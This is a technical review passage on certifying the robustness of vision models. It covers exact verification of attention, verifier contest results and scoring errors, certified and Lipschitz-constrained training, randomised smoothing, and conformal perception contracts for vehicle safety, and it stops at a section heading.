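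For the softmax, *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) calculates the exact worst case that a set of score ranges allows. The paper proves that this worst case always occurs when every score is at its minimum or maximum. With 1,024 patches there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such combinations, but only about a thousand need checking. The program sorts the patches by the value they contribute and tries each cut-off in the sorted list, setting the scores of the patches above it to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. In the knee example, raising the coat's score and lowering the other two gives the true maximum of 0.90.

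No method can do better using the score ranges alone. On small attention models for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny photographs in ten categories), this method certified more images than a standard CROWN-type verifier. It matched or beat both α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the main obstacle to verifying attention exactly is the multiplication of the query by the keys, rather than the softmax. If the query is fixed and only the other inputs vary within simple ranges, a program can find the exact worst case efficiently. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard even with two patches.

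Existing verifiers also give no limit on how loose their bounds are, so when one fails to certify a model, an engineer can't tell whether the model is fragile or the bound is too loose. Ataei bounds the scores and the values they multiply in a single optimisation problem, and the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation size. Halving the perturbation roughly halves the range over which the output can move but cuts the maximum error to about a quarter, so the bound becomes more accurate relative to that range. With simple interval bounds, the error stays at about the same share of the range however small the perturbation is.

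The method was tested on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention operations, or *heads*. On every head, it gave tighter bounds than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Heads in vision transformers do the same arithmetic, so the method may well work on them too. However, the tests bounded one head at a time, and a proof about the largest DINOv3 model would have to combine bounds on 1,280 heads across 40 layers.

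### What the 2025 contest tools proved

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, on six of the 2025 contest's benchmarks, as Kaulen and colleagues report them.

| Network | Input values | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
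| Convolutional network, TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Reduced YOLO | 8,112 | 72 | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The two vision transformers have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16. Both misclassify about four in ten CIFAR-10 images. The benchmark's designers kept the networks small because transformers are hard to verify. They also removed one of the three difficulties described above by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by a constant after training.

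Each property allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 cases, and the next-best tools proved 83 and 67. The designers had already removed images that a simple bound could certify and images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, leaving only cases of intermediate difficulty, so these figures are not certified accuracies.

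The largest DINOv3 model has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the contest's transformers, and even the smallest student, with 21 million parameters, is about 300 times their size. The gap in attention is wider still. The largest DINOv3 model computes 1.3 billion attention scores per image at 512 pixels, while the three-layer transformer computes between two and three thousand. Randomised smoothing scales to larger models than exact verification does, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

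The results also suggest that attention makes verification harder than size alone does. The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, at least 30 times as many as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved about the same share of cases on both benchmarks (64.5% and 62.5%). The comparison is rough because the networks were trained differently and the CIFAR-100 cases include some with counterexamples by design. The α,β-CROWN team also designed the first four benchmarks in the table.

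The YOLO network is a cut-down version of YOLOv2 with a far smaller backbone, and YOLOv2 is itself much older than its relative YOLO26. The network takes images 52 pixels square and predicts 845 boxes. YOLO26 takes images with about 150 times as many pixels and predicts boxes at 8,400 positions. The property is that at least one correct box remains in the network's raw output, so it doesn't cover any later step that removes duplicate boxes.

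The Collins Aerospace benchmark has the largest inputs in the contest, with about as many values as a colour image 640 pixels square. Only two tools produced results for it, and both found counterexamples in all six cases, so neither proved that a property holds for a network at that scale.

### Why a large network can be easy to verify

VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, has 138 million parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many as the contest's transformers. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 cases, which seems surprising given the network's size.

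The explanation is that some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel value vary, while others let all 150,528 vary. The network's first layer computes each output from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood and has 64 outputs at each position, so changing one value affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of its 3.2 million outputs. The affected area grows in later layers, but the sums computed there usually change only slightly, so few ReLUs become unstable. If every value can change, every output of the first layer is uncertain.

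Kaulen and colleagues do not report how many VGG16 cases fall at each extreme. The result shows that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not that it can prove robustness to changes across a whole image.

Another contest benchmark shows that verification can be much easier when the specification describes a scene with a few numbers. It joins a network that generates images of a vehicle ahead to one that estimates the vehicle's distance, and some versions contain vision transformers. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, namely the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 cases.

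### Progress in 2026

Exact verification is still improving. On CIFAR-100, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 cases in 2026 and found counterexamples in 33, leaving 40 undecided, down from 71. Part of the improvement could come from differences in the sampled images.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, also entered the competition. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting the problem into subproblems. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing. The benchmark's designers had removed instances that plain CROWN could prove, so every proof had to come from a more powerful method.

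α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%) in the main group of benchmarks. This is weak evidence of how well it verifies vision models, because nearly a third of the cases involve text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.

A new benchmark shows that even modest growth in model size causes problems for exact verification. It uses convolutional image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. For two of them, Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN results on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

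| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy. It may not be less robust, because the increase in timeouts is larger than the fall in certified accuracy. If the verifier could resolve those timeouts, the wider network might have the higher certified accuracy. A developer who chose between the two by certified accuracy could pick the worse network because it is easier to verify.

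### When verifiers give wrong answers

Most contest benchmarks can't reliably expose a verifier that reports false properties as proved, because nobody knows the right answer unless a tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks avoid this by using networks built so that the right answers are known.

The first encodes 100 logic formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Only half of the formulas can be made true. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, got all 100 right.

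The second, SoundnessBench, is harder to pass. In 2025 it had 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden where standard attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark, found a counterexample to every one. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported 12 properties as proved. CORA found none and reported 18 as proved. According to the benchmark's designers, reporting a false property as proved probably indicates a bug in the verifier.

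These wrong claims earned points under the contest's strict scoring. A counterexample counted as valid only if it violated the property when the organisers ran the network on their own machine. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and so round differently. A search for counterexamples often stops as soon as a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's. If the gap is only 0.0000002, a rounding difference of 0.0000003 can reverse it.

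The organisers therefore also scored the contest with a tolerance of one millionth, accepting counterexamples that missed by no more than that. Under this scoring, NeuralSAT's score on SoundnessBench fell from 420 to −1,500, and CORA's from 180 to −2,700.

The effect on CIFAR-100 was just as large. The tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, nearly twice as many as any other tool, and came first under strict scoring with 1,900 points. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 properties. Since 190 + 29 = 219, at least 19 properties counted as both proved and false. With the tolerance, NNV received exactly 19 penalties and fell to last place with −1,140 points.

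NNV has a mode for larger networks that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. This mode could explain why NNV reported so many "proofs" on CIFAR-100 and why some were wrong, but a bug could too. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which mode NNV used on CIFAR-100. The same doubt applies to the reduced YOLO, where NNV reported 71 of 72 properties as proved, ten more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample there, so nothing contradicted NNV's result. In 2026 NNV proved 93 of the CIFAR-100 properties and found 12 counterexamples without a penalty, which is much closer to the other tools' results.

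But a tolerance can change the property being verified. If a property allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, a counterexample that exceeds this limit by a millionth doesn't disprove it. One tool could correctly prove the property while another found a counterexample that counted only because of the tolerance. The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the inputs. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

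The organisers also run every counterexample with a fixed version of the same software on a CPU. This makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle borderline cases. The reference program also rounds, and most proofs ignore rounding. Some tools try to allow for it, such as PyRAT, whose developers state that its bounds remain sound despite rounding when it runs on a CPU, though it can also use a GPU for speed.

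In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for another tool, nnenum. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Vibecheck, which finished a close second overall, had no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

None of the 1,947 proofs Vibecheck reported was found to be false. By the rule of three, that would put its rate of false proofs below about 0.15%, but only if the contest caught every error and the cases were independent. The contest can't catch every error. For instance, the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" 200 times might have received a perfect score. They acknowledge that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers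 eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

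## Networks designed to carry a robustness guarantee

Most developers don't train networks to be easy to verify, but they can design a network so that a robustness guarantee is easier to obtain. They can train it against worst-case bounds, limit how fast its outputs can change as the image changes, or run it on many noisy copies of the image and take a vote. Each method lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

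### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the loss (the error) on each image as it is. Training for robustness should instead reduce the highest loss that any permitted change to the image could cause:

`worst-case loss = max loss(F(x′), label), over every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε`

Computing this maximum is as hard as verification, so developers approximate it. *Adversarial training* runs an attack on each image and trains on the result, but a better attack might have caused a higher loss. *Certified training* calculates a limit that the loss cannot exceed, usually with interval bounds, but this limit may be far too high. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the loosest bounds produce better networks in practice than tighter ones because their loss varies more smoothly during training.

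The best current methods mix an attack with a bound. One of them, CC-IBP, works with the correct label's lead over each other label:

`lead used in training = (1 − α) · lead under attack + α · lower bound on the lead`

Suppose the only two labels are "pedestrian" and "road", and an attack cuts the lead of "pedestrian" to 1, while interval bounds allow it to fall as low as −3. With α = 0.01, training uses a lead of 0.96, and the loss is 0.32. With α = 0.5, it uses a lead of −1, and the loss is 1.31. A larger α makes training put more weight on tight bounds and less on accuracy.

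De Palma improves on CC-IBP by adding a teacher network, which has the same seven-layer convolutional design as the student but was trained only with adversarial training. An extra loss term pulls the student's features towards the teacher's. The table gives averages over six runs. "Under attack" is the share of images still classified correctly under a strong set of attacks, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

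| Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

The teacher for the first row classifies 88.2% of ordinary images correctly and 73.3% under attack, both higher than its student. But on the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. Making robustness provable therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about 7 points at 2/255 and by 23 points at 8/255.

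Certified training also takes a lot of computation for such small networks. On one GPU, training took from about 5 hours for CIFAR-10 to 4 days for the shrunken ImageNet, and verifying the ImageNet network took about another 12 days. The scores may be slightly too high because De Palma tuned the settings on the test images, as is common in the field.

### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, both determined by a number called the *seed*. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small network on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images for each copy.

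The copies had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At a perturbation size of 0.007, the certified share averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 29 points, and the best and worst copies were more than 80 points apart. On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points.

An engineer could keep the copy with the best result. To test whether that copy would also do well on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared the copies' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images, although chance may explain part of that low figure because each half had only 50 images.

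These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so nothing in training controlled their bounds. Certified training appears to give much steadier results. Over De Palma's six runs, the 95% confidence interval for the student's mean certified accuracy never extended more than half a point either side of the mean. Le and Cao argue that seed variance casts doubt on 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals. That criticism goes too far for methods designed to produce certificates, but their advice to report several runs is sound. For a network with ordinary training, a certificate for one trained copy is almost no evidence about another, so engineers would have to verify the exact weights they deploy and verify again after retraining.

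### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function has a *Lipschitz constant* of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Here the size of a change is its straight-line length, ‖x′ − x‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Let *m*(x) be the lead of the top label over the runner-up, and suppose that the lead over every other label has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. Then, for the top label and any rival,

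`lead at x′ ≥ m(x) − K · ‖x′ − x‖₂`

The right side stays positive, and the label stays the same, for every change shorter than

`R = m(x) / K`

This R is the *certified radius*. Developers usually limit how far the whole list of scores can move, rather than limiting each lead separately. If the scores move a distance *d*, the top score can fall and a rival can rise by *d*/√2 each, so the lead can shrink by √2 · *d*. If a network's scores never move further than its input, a lead of *m*(x) therefore gives a radius of *m*(x)/√2. A lead of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.14, or 36/255, a standard test size for these networks. Unlike branch and bound, calculating this radius takes only one run of the network and one division.

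It is hard to keep K small without making the network useless. The simplest upper bound on K is the product of the layers' own constants. If ten layers can each double a change, the product is 1,024, and the radius for a lead of 0.2 falls below 0.0002. The product can also greatly overestimate K. If one layer doubles changes in one direction and halves them in another, and the next does the reverse, the pair leaves every change at its original length, so its true constant is 1, but the product is 4.

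Layers that preserve the length of every change to their input avoid both problems, because their constants are exactly 1 and so is the product. A matrix with this property is called *orthogonal*, and it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. An ordinary training step breaks this property, and earlier methods for restoring it were so slow that most such networks stayed below about 100 million parameters.

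### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to 2 billion parameters. The training program updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, so the result stays orthogonal. Calculating the rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but training steps in large networks are tiny, so the first few terms of a series approximate it accurately enough. The program removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

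The network also has to combine information from different parts of the image. Attention is unsuitable because it multiplies values that depend on the image, and the slope of such products has no fixed limit, just as *x*² gets steeper as *x* grows. Convolutions are a poor fit too. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with the image edges wrapped around preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly change its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its features by one position, some in each of four directions. Removing the shifts lowered the ordinary accuracy of a CIFAR-10 version from 85.0% to 62.2%.

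On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter model classifies 57.0% of images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A separate version, trained for a radius of 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. The best earlier certified accuracy for a Lipschitz-limited network at radius 1 was 14.2%.

At the smaller radius, size contributed less than one would expect from the headline result. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 percentage points. An earlier network, BRONet, reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters when its developers added synthetic training images. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet.

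Generated training images helped LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, where larger versions overfitted and lost certified accuracy without them. A version with 512 million parameters, trained with these images, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* puts no condition on the network's layers. The program makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label.

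Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. If someone changes the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image still overlap heavily with those of the old one, which limits how far the probabilities can move. For a change of length *d*, the worst case is

`pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)`
`pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ)`

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label is safe until the two probabilities meet, which happens at

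`R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))`

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A change of length 0.3 could reduce pA to 75% and raise pB to 25%, which leaves the label unchanged, but a change of length 0.64 could bring both to 50%.

The radius of 0.64 limits the length of the whole change to an image whose values lie between 0 and 1. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a change of that length spread evenly alters each value by 0.64/√150,528 = 0.0017, or about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255. If the change is confined to fewer values, each can change more, because unchanged values add nothing to the length. Each value in a patch 10 pixels square could change by 9 levels, and a single value could change by 163. But turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which has a length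 of √3, or 1.73. The guarantee does not cover that change, let alone the camera movements that Durand and colleagues study.

### Why the guarantee is statistical, and what it costs

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by counting. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, pA is probably near 0.9 but could be lower. The program therefore uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. Here that limit is about 0.891, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.615. At this confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

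The number of runs also limits the certified radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, the rule-of-three argument, adapted to 99.9% confidence, gives a lower limit of 0.9993 for pA and a radius of 1.6. A million runs would raise the radius to only 2.2.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a small rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. However, when all the copies agree, it takes only twice as many runs to lower the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

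Running time is a bigger problem. Certifying one image typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Even the smallest YOLO26, which takes 1.7 milliseconds per run, would need 17 seconds for 10,000 runs. A vote without a certificate might use only 100 copies of the image, but that would still take 0.17 seconds, too slow for a camera that supplies ten images a second.

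Lin and colleagues avoid most of these runs. Their method treats part of the network as linear near the image, estimates how noise would affect the scores, and samples from that estimate. It was up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the confidence limit accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between the approximation and the real smoothed network. They give a theoretical justification for the approximation, but an engineer would still need to know how large that difference can be.

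### Smoothing on vision transformers

Smoothing only has to run the network, so it works on transformers far too large for exact verification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for BEiT, a 305-million-parameter transformer about 4,000 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the verification contest. Most classifiers do badly on noisy images unless trained on them, so a second network, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, first removes the noise. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by radius. At radius 0, this is the share of images that the vote gets right.

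| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail, and accuracy at radius 0 falls by 18 points. The last row is Sun and colleagues' method, in which one smoothed network picks the noise level and another classifies the image. The certificate uses the smaller of their two radii, so no permitted change can alter either decision. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of up to 17% over an earlier method that also adapts the noise. A fixed σ of 0.5 still does better at every radius up to 1.5, so the adaptive method's advantage is that a single system keeps some guarantee at radius 2.0.

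Developers can also add the noise inside the transformer. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) add it just after the layer that turns patches into embeddings, because that layer is linear and its Lipschitz constant is easy to control. When they added it after the first attention block instead, accuracy did not fall at any noise level. The network had learned to cancel the noise, and nothing could be certified because there was no limit on how much attention could amplify a change.

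One version of the method, which uses a different noise distribution, at first did no better than chance because a constraint inherited from convolutional networks shrank the image signal to about 4% of the noise. Yan and colleagues replaced the constraint and derived a new certificate to match. The repaired version still needs noise with about 1.47 times the standard deviation of Gaussian noise for the same protection. They present the work as a diagnosis of the failure and note that adding Gaussian noise directly to the input gives a tighter certificate.

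### Certified accuracy beside ordinary accuracy

The best ordinary ImageNet score among the backbones described earlier is Perception Encoder's 89.3%. The networks with guarantees are well behind.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | – | – |
| BEiT with smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | at least 64.4% | 52.4% |
| LipNeXt, trained for 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
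| LipNeXt, trained for 1.0 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

Smoothing's certified accuracy at radius 1 is 30 points higher than LipNeXt's, but the comparison is uneven. BEiT and its denoiser were already powerful pretrained networks, while Hu and colleagues have not yet trained LipNeXt on a very large image collection. LipNeXt's guarantee is also deterministic and takes almost no computation. Unlike certified accuracy, Perception Encoder's 89.3% is not a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

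Lipschitz-limited networks are slowly closing the gap with the smoothed transformer. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 35.0% for LiResNet, introduced in 2023, to 41.2% for LipNeXt, and their ordinary accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.0%. If each further doubling in size added another 0.9 points, LipNeXt would need about 25 doublings to reach the smoothed transformer's 64.4%, so progress will have to come from better training or more data.

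Progress is slower still for guarantees that hold when every pixel can change by up to a fixed amount. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's best reported network raised the record for certified accuracy from 64.4% to 64.6%. Ordinary accuracy improved more, from 78.8% for the previous record holder to 81.6%. At 8/255, a Lipschitz-limited network called SortNet still leads with 40.4% certified accuracy, about 5 points ahead of the best ReLU network.

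### Detection and segmentation

All these scores are for classification. Smoothing a segmenter means holding a separate vote for each pixel, so a 512 × 512 image needs 262,144 votes. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 260 pixels could have false certificates. Reducing the chance of any false certificate in the image to 0.1% takes nearly three times as many runs when the copies agree. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2023 that applied certification to medical image segmentation.

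A detector outputs numbers as well as labels. One approach is to take the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.25 can move the median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the original values. If those percentiles for a pedestrian's left edge are 196 and 204 pixels, the median is certain to stay between them. But the program must first decide which boxes in different copies belong to the same pedestrian, and some copies may have no box for that person. Researchers have worked on smoothing for detection since at least 2020 (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Feature-Space Smoothing*).

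Xia and colleagues smooth the backbone instead, so that several tasks can share one guarantee. Their program averages the features of many noisy copies and calculates how similar the result must stay to the original features after an attack. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, where 1 means the same direction. If *c* is the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image, then for a change of length *d*

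`similarity ≥ 2 · Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2) − d/σ) − 1`

With *c* = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and *d* = 0.25, the similarity stays above about 0.75. Xia and colleagues tested the method on encoders including SigLIP 2. They left the encoders' weights unchanged and added a denoiser before each encoder and a small correcting network after it.

A guarantee on the features is enough for tasks that compare feature vectors directly, such as matching an image to a caption. But a detector passes the features through a decoder, which may turn a small difference in them into a missed pedestrian. To extend the guarantee to the detector's bounding boxes, engineers would also have to limit how strongly the decoder reacts to changes in the features.

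## Guarantees for the whole system around a perception model

Engineers can start from the vehicle's safety requirement and work back to the perception model, because a limit on how far a network's features can move does not show that a car will stay in its lane. A car stays in its lane even if its camera system misjudges its position by a few centimetres, so they ask how large the error can become before the car leaves the lane. They then need a proof that the vehicle is safe while the error stays within a bound, and evidence that the error does stay within it. The proof involves the controller and the vehicle's motion, but not the camera's pixels.

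### A perception contract for lane keeping

Suppose a lane is 3.6 metres wide and a car is 1.8 metres wide. The car is in its lane as long as its centre is within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre. A perception model estimates this offset, *d*, with an error *e*. At each step, the controller steers to remove half of the estimated offset, while wind and bumps push the car sideways by *w*, which is at most 0.2 metres:

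`next d = d − 0.5 · (d + e) + w = 0.5 · d − 0.5 · e + w`

If the offset is at most 0.9 metres and the error at most 0.5, the next offset is at most 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.9. So a car that starts in its lane is still in it after one step and, by the same argument, after every later step. With an error of 0.6 metres, a car at the edge of the lane could leave it.

The car can tolerate larger errors near the middle. In general, the permitted error is 1.4 − |d|, which is 1.4 metres at the centre and 0.5 at the edge. A rule of this kind, which gives the permitted estimates for each true state, is called a *perception contract*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions that must hold for every state *x* in a safe set R:

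`conformance: h(x, environment) is in M(x)`
`correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every y in M(x)`

Here *h* is the camera combined with the perception model, M(x) is the set of permitted estimates, *g* is the controller and *f* is the vehicle's motion. Correctness follows from the algebra above, but conformance depends on real images, so researchers check it on data.

A contract also provides a specification that doesn't require defining objects in pixels. For example, "estimate the offset to within half a metre" is a requirement in physical units, and engineers can test it wherever they have an accurate independent measurement of the car's position.

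*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. These systems have 6 and 12 state variables, compared with 3 in earlier work on lane keeping. The algorithm uses the data and the safety requirement to refine a contract, and the result gives the positions and conditions in which the vehicle is safe. The algorithm can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun, which engineers could then exclude from the operational design domain.

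### Following an error through time

Most vehicles have more complicated dynamics, so engineers use *reachability analysis*. A program computes a set containing every state the vehicle could be in after each step and checks that no set includes an unsafe state. Suppose the car starts within 0.1 metres of the centre and the error is at most 0.5. The largest possible offsets after the first three steps are then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 metres, and they never exceed 0.9. With an error bound of 0.7, they are 0.6, 0.85 and 0.975, so the proof fails at the third step. The proof can therefore fail for a safe car if the error bound is looser than it needs to be.

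*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such tools. Four tools analysed 12 systems with neural network controllers. One network, with five layers of 20 units, controls a car's acceleration, and the tools must show that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. The network receives the distance and speeds directly as numbers. The other systems also give their networks numbers directly, so none tests whether a camera could supply those numbers accurately.

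### Conformal prediction with nine test drives

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for obtaining an error bound from data. For the lane-keeping car, it could work like this:

1. Drive the car nine times and record the largest perception error on each drive. In order, the errors in metres are 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.62.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, here 20%.
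3. Calculate *k* = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of drives. Here *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Use the *k*th smallest error, 0.38 metres, as the bound.

If a tenth drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any rank from first (smallest) to tenth (largest) among the ten. It exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% probability. The bound therefore holds for the whole drive with at least 80% probability. Since 0.38 is below the permitted 0.5, the proof that the car stays in its lane also holds with at least 80% probability. The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. It also allows frames within a drive to be correlated, because it uses only the largest error from each drive.

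Higher confidence requires more data. A 95% bound requires at least 19 drives, and a bound that fails once in a billion drives requires 999,999,999. Very low failure rates are therefore no easier to demonstrate this way than by ordinary testing.

### Different bounds in different places

A single bound can be too cautious because perception errors are often larger in some places than in others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates a bound for each one. If the bounds for three regions have failure rates of 2%, 2% and 1%, the probability that any of them fails during a run is at most 5%. A search program chooses the boundaries and divides the 5% among the regions. The reachability analysis then applies each region's bound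 whenever the vehicle could be in that region.

Geng and colleagues first tested their method on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get over a hill. A convolutional network estimates the car's position from blurred images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to calculate the bounds. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than the best result from an earlier method, which varies the bound over time. The bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, close to the 95% target. But verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method.

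The second test involved a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. The reachable sets were only 0.5% smaller than the earlier method's, but the guaranteed distance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 centimetres. Verifying five seconds of driving took 212 hours.

Both guarantees allow the error bounds to fail in one run out of 20. The proof would no longer apply in such a run, though the car would not necessarily crash.

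### When conditions change after calibration

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Rain can break this assumption. If it doubled every error in the nine-drive example, six of the nine drives would exceed the 0.38-metre bound. The failure rate would be about two in three rather than one in five, and the change would not show up in the calculation.

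Geng and colleagues describe the blur in Mountain Car as a distribution shift. It is one for the network, which was trained on images without blur, but the calibration runs included it. The result therefore shows that calibration can account for a known problem, but not that the guarantee would hold under a new one.

The calibration also depends on the controller, which determines where the vehicle goes and hence what its camera records. If engineers replace the controller, they need to calibrate again even if the perception model and the weather stay the same.

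Peper and colleagues' method for checking whether a guarantee still holds in a new environment can detect large changes. In a simulation without images, an agent moved towards a target using noisy position estimates. When conditions had not changed, the method gave a confidence of 65% to 78% that the old error rates still applied. It gave zero in all ten changed environments, where the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 50.5% and 2.5%. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not clearly classify them. The confidence is a median over all states, so a problem affecting fewer than half of them might barely lower it.

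### Making the controller allow for errors

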